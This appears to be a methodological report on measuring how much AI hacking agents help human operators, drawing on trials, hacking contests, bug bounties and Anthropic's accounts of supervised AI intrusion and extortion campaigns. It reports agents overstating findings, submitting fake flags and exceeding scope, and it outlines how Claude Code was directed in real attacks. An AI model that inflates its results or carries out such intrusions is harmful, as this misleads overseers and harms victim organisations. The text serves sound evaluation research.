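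The cheapest success can give a misleading idea of the average cost. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) estimates that the model's quickest break-in to a simulated corporate network, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, cost $50 in computing. The model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, so its cost per success is the average cost of the 12 runs, which is probably more than $50. A set-up error also gave the model a head start.

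### How many agents one person can handle

Robotics researchers faced this problem two decades ago. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, proposed a formula for the number of robots that one person can control at once:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot works usefully after an instruction, and interaction time is how much of the person's time it then needs. If a hacking agent runs for four hours and needs ten minutes of attention, the fan-out is 240/10 = 24, so an operator with 24 such agents would be busy every minute.

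The operator couldn't keep all 24 agents working, because their requests for help would sometimes overlap. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of two coding agents that pause at the same time with questions for the same person, so one has to wait. If 24 agents need help at random moments, a standard queueing model gives about 20 completed runs every four hours instead of 24. Three or four agents are stopped at any given moment, yet the operator is idle about 15% of the time.

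Interaction time also rises with the number of agents. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps take longer when there are more robots. If this extra time doubles the attention each hacking agent needs, from ten minutes to twenty, the ceiling falls from 24 agents to 12.

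Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated drone operators. Including waiting times cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. The reduction was 36% even in a highly automated system. The same reductions would bring 24 agents down to 8 or 15, although hacking agents and drones may need different kinds of attention.

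People who supervise coding agents run even fewer. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers with experience of parallel sessions. Most worked with two to four at once, and the most they had ever run was usually between three and eight. They often discovered late that an agent had stopped to ask a question. One developer who ran five or six said they were almost constantly answering questions or redirecting the agents. Hackers may be able to run more, since they may not need to inspect their agents' work as carefully as programmers do.

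The trial by Yu and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how many hacking agents one person can direct at once. The median operator intervened 44 times in eight hours. If each intervention took two minutes, including reading, one agent took up 88 minutes of the operator's time, so an operator could direct at most about five. But these operators had only one network to attack, so they may have intervened more often than they would have with other agents waiting.

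A trial can directly measure how many agents an operator can keep working at once by giving her more targets than she can handle. Researchers then sample the session logs every minute and count the agents that are working, which is close to the method Olsen and Wood used for robots. An agent that repeats a hopeless password attack is active without making progress, so researchers also need to count successes.

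The targets should be separate networks, because twenty agents on one small network would mostly repeat one another's work, an example of what Olsen and Wood call task saturation.

People who handle more agents don't necessarily control them better. Long and colleagues tested a dashboard that raised the average peak number of agents from 2.31 to 3.25 and the number of tasks completed per minute by 63%. It did not significantly improve developers' sense of control or how successful they thought they were at redirecting agents. A hacking trial should therefore record overreach for each run, since an operator with ten agents may notice less of it.

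### Checking claimed results

Agents can produce convincing reports of break-ins that didn't happen. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, one agent described a suspected password-reset flaw as an account takeover, although nobody had shown that the reset worked. The share of claims that prove true is therefore worth measuring as a separate outcome.

The 20 operators reported 411 candidate findings, and the 20 unaided participants reported 139. The experts rejected 25.5% of the operators' candidates, leaving about 306. The unaided group's averages imply that the experts accepted about 112 of its candidates.

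Operators claimed 13.6 more findings per person than the other group. Checking the claims reduced the gap to 9.7, so counting unchecked claims would have overstated the uplift by 40%. The ratio between the groups changed much less, from 3.0 to 2.7, because checking removed a similar share of each group's claims.

The people who check claims should not know which condition each claim came from. Yu and colleagues don't report whether their experts knew. If knowing had led the experts to reject another 10% of the operators' original claims, the operators' lead would have shrunk by two findings per person. The study's scoring method gives some protection, because the experts rated each distinct finding once and everyone who made it got the same points. The two groups had 46 findings in common, so the severity ratings of those couldn't favour either group. But 58 findings came only from operators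 and 16 only from unaided participants, so the ratings of those could have been biased.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends removing identifying information, shuffling the outputs and using graders who have no other role in the study. For a hacking trial, the procedure could be:

1. Someone outside the grading team rewrites every claim in the same short format, because an agent's prose is easy to recognise.
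2. That person attaches the evidence and removes names, tool logos and other signs of the condition.
3. Two graders independently decide whether the evidence proves the claim, and a third settles disagreements.
4. Where possible, a technician repeats the claimed break-in on a fresh copy of the network.
5. The graders guess which condition each claim came from. If they are usually right, the blinding failed.

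At 15 minutes per claim, one grader would need about 137 hours to check the 550 claims in this trial. Researchers should also publish the number of true claims beside the share of claims that are true, since someone who reports only one finding they are certain of will have a perfect share.

### People and runs are different units

An agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, even with the same instructions. The AI Security Institute ran a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview ten times on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, and the model completed the attack six times. At that rate, a single run would have a 40% chance of failing.

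A hundred autonomous runs are enough to estimate an agent's success rate to within about 10 percentage points, but they don't measure how much operators differ, because no operators took part. A hundred runs by one operator measure only how well that person does with the agent, and another operator might do much worse.

Suppose ten operators each direct ten agents against separate networks. The trial has 100 runs but only ten people, and a careless operator may spoil all ten of hers. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between operators. If it is 0.3, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision is

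100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 27

Analysing the 100 runs as if they came from 100 people would make the result look far more certain than it is. A simple remedy is to average each operator's runs and compare those averages. Likewise, the operators' 306 accepted findings came from 20 people, so they aren't 306 independent pieces of evidence about uplift.

The number of networks is also a sample size. More operators or more runs on one network improve the estimate for that network, but finding out whether the result holds on other networks requires testing more of them.

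### What a few autonomous runs can rule out

If an agent's true success rate is p, its chance of failing all n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Researchers commonly rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%.

One failed run rules out very few success rates. The one in the trial by Yu and colleagues left open any rate up to 95%, because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time still fails one run in twenty.

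At the 5% level, three failures in a row would rule out the operators' success rate of 65% for the agent. An agent with that rate would fail twice in a row 12% of the time (0.35²) and three times in a row 4% of the time (0.35³). Ruling out the unaided participants' 15% would take 19 failures in a row. A single success among those runs would change the calculation, so researchers should set the number of runs beforehand instead of stopping when the results look convincing.

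The same arithmetic works for successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts on the simulated corporate network, which rules out a true success rate below about 78%.

Ten runs per model can reveal a large difference but not a moderate one. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. If the two models were equally likely to succeed, a gap of three or more would still occur about one time in four.

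### How many participants a trial needs

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. For success rates p₁ and p₂ with an average of p̄, the approximate number of people needed in each condition is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

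Among unaided participants, 15% reached the internal network, compared with 65% of operators. Detecting a difference that large takes about 14 people per condition. Detecting a difference between 45% and 65% takes about 96, because the gap is two-fifths as wide and the required number is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap.

| Success rates to tell apart | 80% power, 5% false alarms | 95% power, 5% false alarms | 80% power, 0.5% false alarms |
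|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 65% | 14 | 22 | 24 |
| 45% and 65% | 96 | 158 | 164 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 | 2,434 | 2,495 |

The formula is slightly optimistic for small groups. A standard correction raises 14 to about 18 and 96 to about 106.

The right-hand columns follow two recommendations. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues for at least 95% power because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The guidelines recommend the 0.5% threshold mainly to avoid false alarms, which could set bad precedents in a young field. The argument for high power seems stronger for a decision about releasing a hacking agent, but both recommendations make trials more expensive.

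*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also recommends that trials be able to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, and gives an uplift of 5 as an example. If that means 5 percentage points, the bottom row suggests that almost no hacking trial could detect an effect that small. Researchers can instead publish a confidence interval to show which effects remain possible. For example, most estimates in RAND's chatbot trial were not statistically significant, but that didn't show that the chatbots had no effect.

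#### Comparing levels of supervision

A trial comparing an agent with no AI can be small if the effect is as large as the one Yu and colleagues found. The difference between two levels of supervision will probably be much smaller, because both groups have the same agent. If approving every command lowers success from 65% to 45%, a trial with 20 people at each level would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time, even though the approvals caused one operator in five to fail.

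Comparing four levels with 96 people each would take 384 participants. They would also submit about 7,900 claims for experts to check, if they submitted at the same rate as participants in the trial by Yu and colleagues. Most research teams would do better to compare only two levels.

Autonomous runs can reduce the number of participants needed for one important comparison. If hundreds of runs have shown that an agent working alone succeeds 45% of the time, researchers need about 48 people instead of 192 to test whether operators reach 65%. They don't need a second group of people because the autonomous condition has no participants.

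Small studies are still worth doing to describe how people work with an agent. Watching ten operators might reveal that they approve commands without reading them. But *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* says that larger studies will capture more of the ways people work with AI, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns against overstating what small samples show.

### Pairs and crossover designs

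Matching people before random assignment can make a trial more precise, depending on how well the matching predicts their results. If the correlation between partners' results is 0.3, pairing cuts the required number of participants by about 30%, from 96 per condition to 67. If experience hardly predicts success with an agent, pairing by experience gains almost nothing. The analysis also has to use the pairs, as Yu and colleagues did when they counted how often the operator beat the matched unaided participant.

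A crossover design goes further by having each person work in both conditions, so differences in skill largely cancel out. Long and colleagues used one to test their dashboard with only 16 developers. Each developer did two programming projects, one with the dashboard and one without. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups, which differed in the order of the work and in which project came with the dashboard. A hacking trial could do the same with two networks of similar difficulty.

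The weakness of a crossover trial is carry-over, where the first session changes how people perform in the second. An operator who watches an agent break into a network may learn a technique she can later use without AI. Suppose unaided people normally succeed 15% of the time, but 25% of the time after a session with the agent. If half the participants use the agent first, the average unaided rate is 20%. If people directing the agent succeed 65% of the time, the trial would report an uplift of 45 percentage points instead of 50.

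Varying the order doesn't remove this bias, because working unaided first may not teach people anything equally useful about directing an agent. Researchers running a drug trial can wait for the first drug to leave the body, but participants in these studies won't forget what they learned. Comparing only the first sessions avoids carry-over but loses most of the benefit of the design.

Crossover designs are more promising for comparing levels of supervision, since everyone directs an agent in both sessions and learns broadly similar things. But habits may still carry over. For example, someone who spends a day approving every command without reading it may also pay less attention the next day.

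### How quickly results go out of date

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a network that the AI Security Institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. By May, a newer version had also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at this network, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in.

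Results from a trial that began in April could easily have come out after December. The autonomous success rate would have been out of date by then, and so would the operator increment, since an operator can't raise the success rate of an agent that always succeeds. The number of agents per person may also rise as agents need less help.

The unaided success rate should change more slowly, because it depends on people and ordinary tools. Researchers can therefore keep a sealed copy of the network, rerun the autonomous condition whenever an important model appears, and recruit a small new group of operators when the autonomous results change substantially. Because the new operators and the old unaided group were not randomised together, they may differ in skill. Recruiting a few new unaided participants at the same time would help to detect such a difference.

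Reassuring results go out of date faster than alarming ones. If operators could break into a network with an April model, a better December model is unlikely to make that harder unless it refuses more requests. But a finding that operators gained little from the April model is almost no evidence of what they could do with the December one.

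## What competitions and bug bounties can show

Trials are slow, but security contests and bug bounties produce new results constantly. In a bug bounty, an organisation pays outsiders who find and report flaws in its systems. A large contest can attract a thousand teams and give them dozens of newly written challenges in one weekend, whereas the trial by Yu and colleagues had 40 participants and one network. The leading entrants also have prizes, money or reputation at stake.

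The drawback is that nobody assigns entrants to a condition. Each team decides for itself whether to use an agent, and the teams that do may be more skilled or more committed than the teams that don't. The gap between their results is therefore a sum:

observed gap = effect of the agent on the AI teams + selection bias

Selection bias is the gap in results there would have been between the AI teams and the other teams if none of them had used AI. Nobody can measure it directly in a contest, because the AI teams have no unaided results.

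### The NeuroGrid contest

Hack The Box runs hacking exercises and sells training for people and AI agents. In November 2025 it held NeuroGrid, a 72-hour CTF with 36 challenges in nine subjects. According to its report for security executives, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, 1,337 human-only teams and 156 AI-agent teams registered. People supervised the agents, so the AI teams were roughly in the directed-agent condition.

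Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 441 of 958 human-only teams (46%) and 87 of 120 AI teams (72.5%) completed at least one, a gap of 26.5 percentage points. The report gives the AI teams' rate as 73.3%, which doesn't match these counts.

The report's headline figures are larger, and they compare different things.

| Headline figure | What it compares | Teams included |
|---|---|---|
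| 3.2 times the solve rate | The average of separate ratios for each challenge | Attempted at least one challenge |
| 70% higher solve rate | 27% of challenges solved and 16% | Completed at least one challenge |
| 1.4 times faster | Median solve times | Solved the challenge in question |
| 4.1 times faster | Median solve times | The same, within the top 5% of teams |

Averaging ratios gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anyone solved. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and human-only teams solve it 20% of the time, while on another challenge the rates are 4% and 0.5%. The ratios are 2 and 8, which average 5, although the AI teams' overall solve rate is only about twice as high. If 27% and 16% are averages over the teams that completed something, the average active AI team in NeuroGrid solved about 20% of the challenges and the average active human-only team about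 7%, a ratio of roughly 2.7.

The AI teams' advantage in solving challenges shrank towards the top of the rankings, while their advantage in speed grew.

| Teams | Ratio of solve rates | Ratio of speeds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The shrinking ratio may be only a ceiling effect. If the best human-only teams already solve 60% of the challenges, no other group can have a solve rate more than 1.67 times as high. The top tier is also small, with only six AI teams if Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group separately. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, but there were eight times as many human-only teams, so one of them was more likely to be exceptional.

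The ratio was 2.40 on the easiest challenges, peaked at 3.89 on medium ones and fell to 2.97 on hard ones. Hack The Box concludes that companies should give AI tools to mid-career staff first, since they do work of medium difficulty. But it based its career tiers on contest rankings, not job histories. In percentage points, the gap shrank from 23.5 on the easiest challenges (42.6% and 19.1%) to 14.2 on the next level (20.1% and 5.9%), even though the ratio rose.

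The ratio varied by subject, from 1.68 in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding. The report describes the elite teams as near parity in coding and reverse engineering, but its ratios for those teams are 2.09 and 2.17, which would mean that AI teams solved about twice as many.

The speed comparison is harder to interpret because it includes only the teams that solved each challenge. If an agent lets slower teams finish challenges they would otherwise have abandoned, their times raise the AI group's median and make agents look slower than they are. The published results also conflict. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes AI teams as marginally slower on average across all solving teams, whereas Hack The Box's report describes them as 43% faster. Both could be right if one figure is an overall average and the other uses medians for each challenge,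 but neither source explains the difference.

### How much of the gap selection could explain

Teams had to connect an agent to the contest to enter NeuroGrid's AI division, which may have put off casual entrants. Suppose that without AI, 60% of committed teams and 20% of casual ones would complete at least one challenge. If 65% of the human-only teams were committed, 46% of that group would succeed, as in NeuroGrid. If 90% of the AI teams were committed, 56% of that group would have succeeded without AI. Selection bias would then account for 10 points of the 26.5-point gap between the two groups, and the agents' effect would be 16.5 points.

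Selection could also work in the opposite direction. Strong hackers who are proud of their manual skills may prefer the human-only division, and people who depend on an agent may enter the other one. The agents' true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the observed gap.

Leaving out inactive teams can add to the problem. A team that registers but never attempts a challenge may have forgotten about the contest, or it may have failed to get its agent working. Failures of the second kind should count when measuring the effect of offering an agent. NeuroGrid's analysis leaves out inactive teams, which made up 23% of the registered AI teams and 28% of the human-only ones. Among all registered teams, 56% of AI teams and 33% of human-only teams completed at least one challenge. That gap of 23 percentage points is almost 4 points smaller than the gap among active teams.

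The "70% higher" figure also excludes active teams that solved nothing. Including them would raise the AI teams' advantage from a ratio of 1.7 to roughly 2.7, because a larger share of the human-only teams had no solves. Neither exclusion explains most of the gap, so the main uncertainty is who chose to use an agent.

Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid the largest controlled comparison of its kind, but teams chose which of the two groups to join. The company's commercial interest may have influenced which ratios it put on the cover, and its advice to train staff in both security and AI fits what it sells, but that doesn't make its counts wrong.

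### Claude's contests in 2025

Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests during 2025, most of them designed for people. The results are now useful mainly as history, because later models have succeeded against much harder targets.

| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| Student network defence, qualifier | 10th of 28 teams |
| picoCTF (mainly for high-school students) | 297th of 10,460 teams; 32 of 41 challenges |
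| Hack The Box AI vs Human | 30th of 161 teams; 19 of 20 challenges |
| Student network defence, regional | 6th of 9 teams |
| PlaidCTF | No challenges solved |
| DEF CON CTF qualifier | No challenges solved |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies | 39th of about 180 teams; 15 of 30 challenges |

In the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 challenges within an hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and fell to 39th. Both rankings are accurate, so an evaluation's time limit determines whether Claude appears close to the best teams or well behind them.

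Percentile ranks also depend on how many weak entrants the organiser counts. Claude placed 297th in picoCTF, which was in the top 3% of all teams but the top 5% of the 6,533 teams that solved anything. It placed 30th in the Hack The Box contest, in the top 19% of the 161 teams that Anthropic counts. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports 403 human teams for what appears to be the same contest, which would put 30th place in the top 8%.

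Anthropic's staff contributed different amounts in different contests. In the Hack The Box contest, a researcher started Claude 32 minutes late and then went back to an unrelated task, so the run was close to the autonomous condition. Several copies of Claude worked on different challenges at once. In picoCTF, staff sometimes pasted challenges into a chat window and discussed them with Claude, and at other times gave it a machine with hacking tools. Claude progressed most slowly in chat. This is consistent with agents helping more than chat alone, but staff used the two setups at different points in the contest, when different challenges were left to solve.

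More supervision would probably have helped in at least one case. During a defence contest, Claude could never log on to a particular server because the server displayed an animated aquarium that filled the model's working memory. The scaffold then summarised the session and started a fresh copy, which had no record of trying to log on. An operator watching the screen would have noticed this within minutes.

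It is much less clear what an operator could have added in the Airbnb contest. She might have redirected Claude when it got stuck, as people did for the agent in Tang and colleagues' contest. But the remaining 15 challenges may have been too hard for Claude even with good advice. To find out, Anthropic could have given half the copies of Claude an operator after the first hour.

### When human entrants use AI

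Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab runs picoCTF and has kept logs of every contest since 2021. Kearns and colleagues, who work there, found that the results changed abruptly in 2026, a year after Claude entered. All of the top 50 teams solved every challenge, so only their finishing times separated them. In earlier years, the teams ranked 6th to 50th solved between 71% and 92% of the hard challenges. Across the whole field, the solve rate on hard challenges rose from 5–7% to over 18%.

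They consider AI the most plausible main cause. CyLab can't confirm this from its logs, because it doesn't see what software participants run on their own computers, but some participants were certainly using agents. Several contacted CyLab after their agents had found fake flags on other websites and submitted them without checking. Some were contesting disqualification, saying they hadn't meant to cheat.

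The researchers consider three other explanations: easier challenges, leaked solutions and a stronger field. The speed of the first solves is good evidence against leaks, which usually lead to a later burst of solves by weaker teams. The median hard challenge was first solved five minutes after the contest opened, compared with about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025. That median is weak evidence about typical entrants, though, because it reflects only the fastest team on each challenge.

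A change in who entered is harder to rule out. Kearns and colleagues count 2,978 teams in 2026, far fewer than the 10,460 that Anthropic gives for 2025, though the two counts may use different definitions. If the field did shrink that much, the teams that stayed may have been keener, which would raise the average solve rate even without AI. Keener teams would not easily explain why the top 50 suddenly tied.

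As in a trial, hidden AI use in the comparison group makes agents look less useful. If 20% of NeuroGrid's human-only teams secretly used agents and did as well as the declared AI teams, the other 80% had a success rate of about 39%, compared with 46% for the whole group, and the true gap was 33 points instead of 26.5. An unusually committed group of AI teams makes agents look more useful, so the two biases could roughly cancel out, but nobody knows the size of either. Hidden use may have been less common at NeuroGrid than at picoCTF 2026 because NeuroGrid took place four months earlier.

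*Skill or Shortcut?* is the clearest evidence here on contests in 2026, but it can't rank agents against people because CyLab doesn't know which teams were agents and which were people. The paper also describes an autonomous agent that briefly led several contests in late 2025. The agent's advantage came mostly in the opening hours, as Claude's did in the Airbnb contest.

### XBOW's rise on HackerOne

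HackerOne is a platform where hackers report flaws to companies and earn money and ranking points. In June 2025 a start-up called XBOW announced that its agent, also called XBOW, had topped HackerOne's US leaderboard. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, reported that the agent was also first worldwide for the second quarter.

The agent's place on the leaderboard also reflects a lot of human work, although the company describes the agent as needing no human input, which may be accurate for a single run. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* explains how staff built a system to score possible targets and pick the most promising. People also helped to interpret the rules of each bounty programme. They sometimes got this wrong, and one programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW.

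XBOW's founder told CyberScoop that people mainly guided the agent at the start and validated its findings at the end. The CyberScoop article, *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, also reports that engineers adjusted the system when a task took more than 100 attempts. The final check was compulsory because HackerOne's rules, which Prins set out in *Welcome, Hackbots*, require human experts to investigate and confirm an agent's findings before submitting them.

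XBOW's rank therefore reflects the work of both the agent and the company directing it. The accuracy of its submissions is partly due to the people who reviewed the agent's findings. If they rejected half of those findings before submission, the agent alone was much less accurate than XBOW's submissions, but XBOW doesn't publish how many they rejected.

The company does publish what happened to the reports it submitted.

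| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged (accepted but not yet resolved) | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative (no action needed) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

Bug bounty programmes had accepted 433 of the 886 XBOW reports they had decided on, or 49%. Counting every duplicate as a correct finding would raise this to 72%. Both figures contradict XBOW's statement that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue. XBOW also lists severity ratings for 885 reports from the previous 90 days, about a third of them high or critical. Since 885 is about twice the total number of accepted reports, many of those ratings must belong to duplicates, rejected reports or reports still under review.

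#### What the ranking counts

The leaderboard ranks hackers by reputation. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, an accepted report earns 7 points, plus 10 to 50 more depending on the size of any bounty. An informative report loses no points, and one judged not applicable loses 5 unless the hacker withdraws it. A hacker with 150 accepted reports in the lowest bounty tier therefore gets 2,550 points, more than the 2,280 for a hacker with 40 in the highest tier. This scoring suits an agent that can test thousands of websites.

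*Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* puts XBOW's earnings since February 2024 at less than $40,000, or under $100 per accepted report. Many of those reports went to programmes that pay nothing, and some payments were still pending. XBOW's founder told CyberScoop that the agent had cost more to run than it had earned.

A reputation rank also doesn't show how many targets XBOW tried, how many hours its staff worked, or what the same staff could have found without the agent, so it can't be used to estimate uplift or the operator increment. Comparing XBOW with individual hackers is particularly unfair because XBOW had a team and investors. HackerOne responded by separating individuals from groups, as it explained in *Hacking in the Age of AI*.

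### Accepted and rejected reports since then

Williams, in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, cites HackerOne's 2025 report that agents submitted more than 1,100 bug reports, nearly half of them valid. XBOW alone had submitted about 1,060 by June 2025, so if the periods largely overlap, these figures describe one company more than they describe agents in general. Cross-site scripting, a common type of website flaw, made up 78% of the valid reports. That may reflect what the agents' owners told them to look for as well as what the agents could find.

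The available figures for 2026 don't separate agents from people. HackerOne announced that submissions had grown by 76% in a year, with about 25% confirmed as exploitable. The agents' figure was nearly half, but experts had to check every agent's report before submission, so the difference doesn't show that agents are more accurate.

The software company Elastic received more than 1,390 bug bounty reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. Elastic says in *Agents vs. agents* that its automated analysis rejects roughly 70% of the reports it examines, after HackerOne has filtered out others. Elastic blames AI for the increase, but it doesn't say which reports came from AI or how often those were right.

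Acceptance rates can change quickly for reasons other than the model, as they did at curl, a widely used open-source program. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that fewer than 5% of reports in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. By April 2026, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* put the confirmed rate at 15–16%, even though almost every report now involved AI. Volume had also doubled, so curl was receiving at least six times as many reports of real vulnerabilities. Better models probably helped, but curl had also stopped paying bounties, which removed a reason to send in junk.

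Even if people reported fewer simple bugs, the drop would be hard to interpret. *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) cites a HackerOne survey in which 68% of researchers said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties. People may still be able to find simple bugs but leave them to agents because they expect the agents to report them first.

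### Disclosures that would make the data usable

Wordfence, which runs a bounty programme for WordPress software, has asked every reporter about AI use since late November 2025. It pays the same either way, so reporters have little reason to lie. Its paper *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) shows that the share of reports involving AI rose from 16% to about 66% by spring. If Wordfence also published acceptance rates for reports with and without AI, readers could compare them, although "some form of AI" covers everything from asking a chatbot one question to running a fully autonomous search.

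Organisers and companies would need to publish more than this.

| Disclosure | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Model, scaffold and number of agents for each entrant | A "human-only" team may use AI, and one AI entry may be many copies |
| Hours worked and interventions made by people | "Autonomous" results may include a lot of human work |
| Team size and results from earlier contests | AI teams may have been stronger to begin with |
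| Teams that registered, started and solved something, by group | Leaving out inactive teams can change the gap |
| Attempts, solves and times for each team and challenge | An average of ratios can't be converted into other measures |
| Targets tried and who chose them | A count of successes has no denominator |
| Findings that reviewers discarded before submission | Human checking hides the agent's false claims |
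| Accepted, duplicate, rejected and pending reports | "Validated" can mean several things |
| Actions outside the permitted scope | A high rank can hide overreach |

Researchers could use earlier results to compare AI teams with human-only teams that had similar records before agents became common. This would remove some of the selection bias, but not differences in motivation or in how much time each team had for the competition.

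Contest organisers could avoid most of the bias by randomly choosing which teams get an agent first. Half of the teams that sign up for an AI division would use agents in the first half of the contest, and the rest would get theirs for the second half, with new challenges. Organisers would compare the two groups' results from the first half only. To detect a gap of 23 points among all registered teams, as in NeuroGrid, the contest would need about 73 teams in each group, or 146 in total. NeuroGrid's AI division had 156. Holding the first half in person would make it harder for the waiting teams to use AI secretly.

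## Reports of human-supervised AI intrusions in 2025

Much of the public detail on how criminals and spies directed AI agents in 2025 comes from Anthropic, which can examine how people use Claude. The company described two campaigns at length. In one, a criminal stole organisations' data and demanded money to keep it private. In the other, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, a group spied on companies and government agencies. Anthropic is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

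### Who decided what

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes the extortion campaign. The operator used Claude Code against possibly 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, government bodies and emergency services. The operator demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000, and occasionally more. An instruction file gave Claude the operator's preferred methods and rules for prioritising targets.

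Anthropic's accounts don't make clear how closely this person directed the agent. In its August report, Anthropic called the file only a guide and said Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take and how to word the demands. In November, it described people in the same case as "very much in the loop". Both descriptions could be right if the operator kept giving instructions and Claude chose how to carry them out. But in Anthropic's mock-up of a session summary, the operator had disabled confirmations, so Claude may have acted without waiting for approval. Anthropic describes Claude as both a consultant and an active participant, which suggests that the campaign mixed the chat and directed-agent conditions.

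The November report, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes supervision in more detail. GTG-1002's operators chose roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude Code scanned networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to reach further systems, and the final choice of data to take.

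| Decision | Extortion campaign | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Which organisations to attack | The operator's written priorities, plus whatever scans turned up | Operators |
| When to start breaking in | Not reported | Operators, after reviewing Claude's findings |
| How to break in | Claude, guided by the operator's preferred methods | Claude |
| Whether to use stolen credentials | Not reported | Operators |
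| Which data to take | Claude | Operators, from Claude's recommendations |
| What to do next | Claude suggested ransom amounts and drafted the demands | Operators, who apparently passed access to other teams |

GTG-1002's arrangement is close to the stage-approval level in the hypothetical protocol for comparing levels of supervision. In a post summarizing its full report, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The median operator in the trial by Yu and colleagues intervened 44 times in eight hours. The two counts may not be comparable, because Anthropic counted only critical decisions and didn't say whether a "campaign" means one target or all 30.

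The group's working hours also suggest that the agents depended on people. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, usage logs showed that the group mostly worked from 9am to 6pm, took weekends off and appeared inactive on a Chinese holiday. Agents that could finish an intrusion alone would not have to stop soon after their operators went home for the weekend, as they would if they needed approval every few hours.

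### What the 80 to 90% could mean

Anthropic's full report says that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently, but it doesn't define a unit of tactical work or show the calculation. The company has also described the percentage as a share of several different things. Two of the descriptions come from Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities. Graham's December 2025 testimony to Congress is recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

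| The AI's share of | Where Anthropic used it | What investigators would have to count |
|---|---|---|
| "Tactical work" | Full report | Actions such as scans and break-ins, but not strategy |
| "The campaign" | Summary post | Everything, including choosing targets and preparing software |
| "Campaign tasks" | Graham's written testimony | Tasks, whatever their size |
| "Work that previously required humans" | Graham's spoken testimony | The labour a human team would have needed |

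These measures can differ widely for the same campaign. Suppose an agent completes 17 of a campaign's 20 tasks, and people do the other three. The agent runs for 100 hours and issues 2,000 commands. People spend 200 hours building the scaffold beforehand and four hours on approvals, during which they send ten messages. The agent then accounts for 85% of the tasks, over 99% of the commands and messages, and 33% of the hours.

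Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the scaffold was the hardest part of the GTG-1002 system and took a lot of human labour. The operators could then enter a target and press a button. Counting only the work after that point is reasonable for estimating how much attention each new target needs, but it understates what people contributed to the operation.

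Anthropic bases its estimate on the campaign's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic originally wrote "thousands per second" in its summary post and corrected this the next day.) Claude also took in far more data than it produced as text, which Anthropic takes as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information instead of writing explanations for people.

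Nobody can approve several requests a second, so the request rate is good evidence that most of the work ran without a person checking each step. It doesn't show who planned the steps, because the rate could be the same whether Claude chose each one or people had written a fixed sequence into the scaffold. A figure of 80 to 90% also can't be derived from the request rate. If an intrusion involved 1,000 requests and six human decisions, people would account for only 0.6% of the total.

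The estimate must therefore involve some other count or judgement. Anthropic's investigators had the usage records and may have had good reasons for their figure, but outsiders can't reproduce it. Even an exact figure would measure how much of the work each party did, which is different from how much each contributed to the result.

### Agent hours and human minutes

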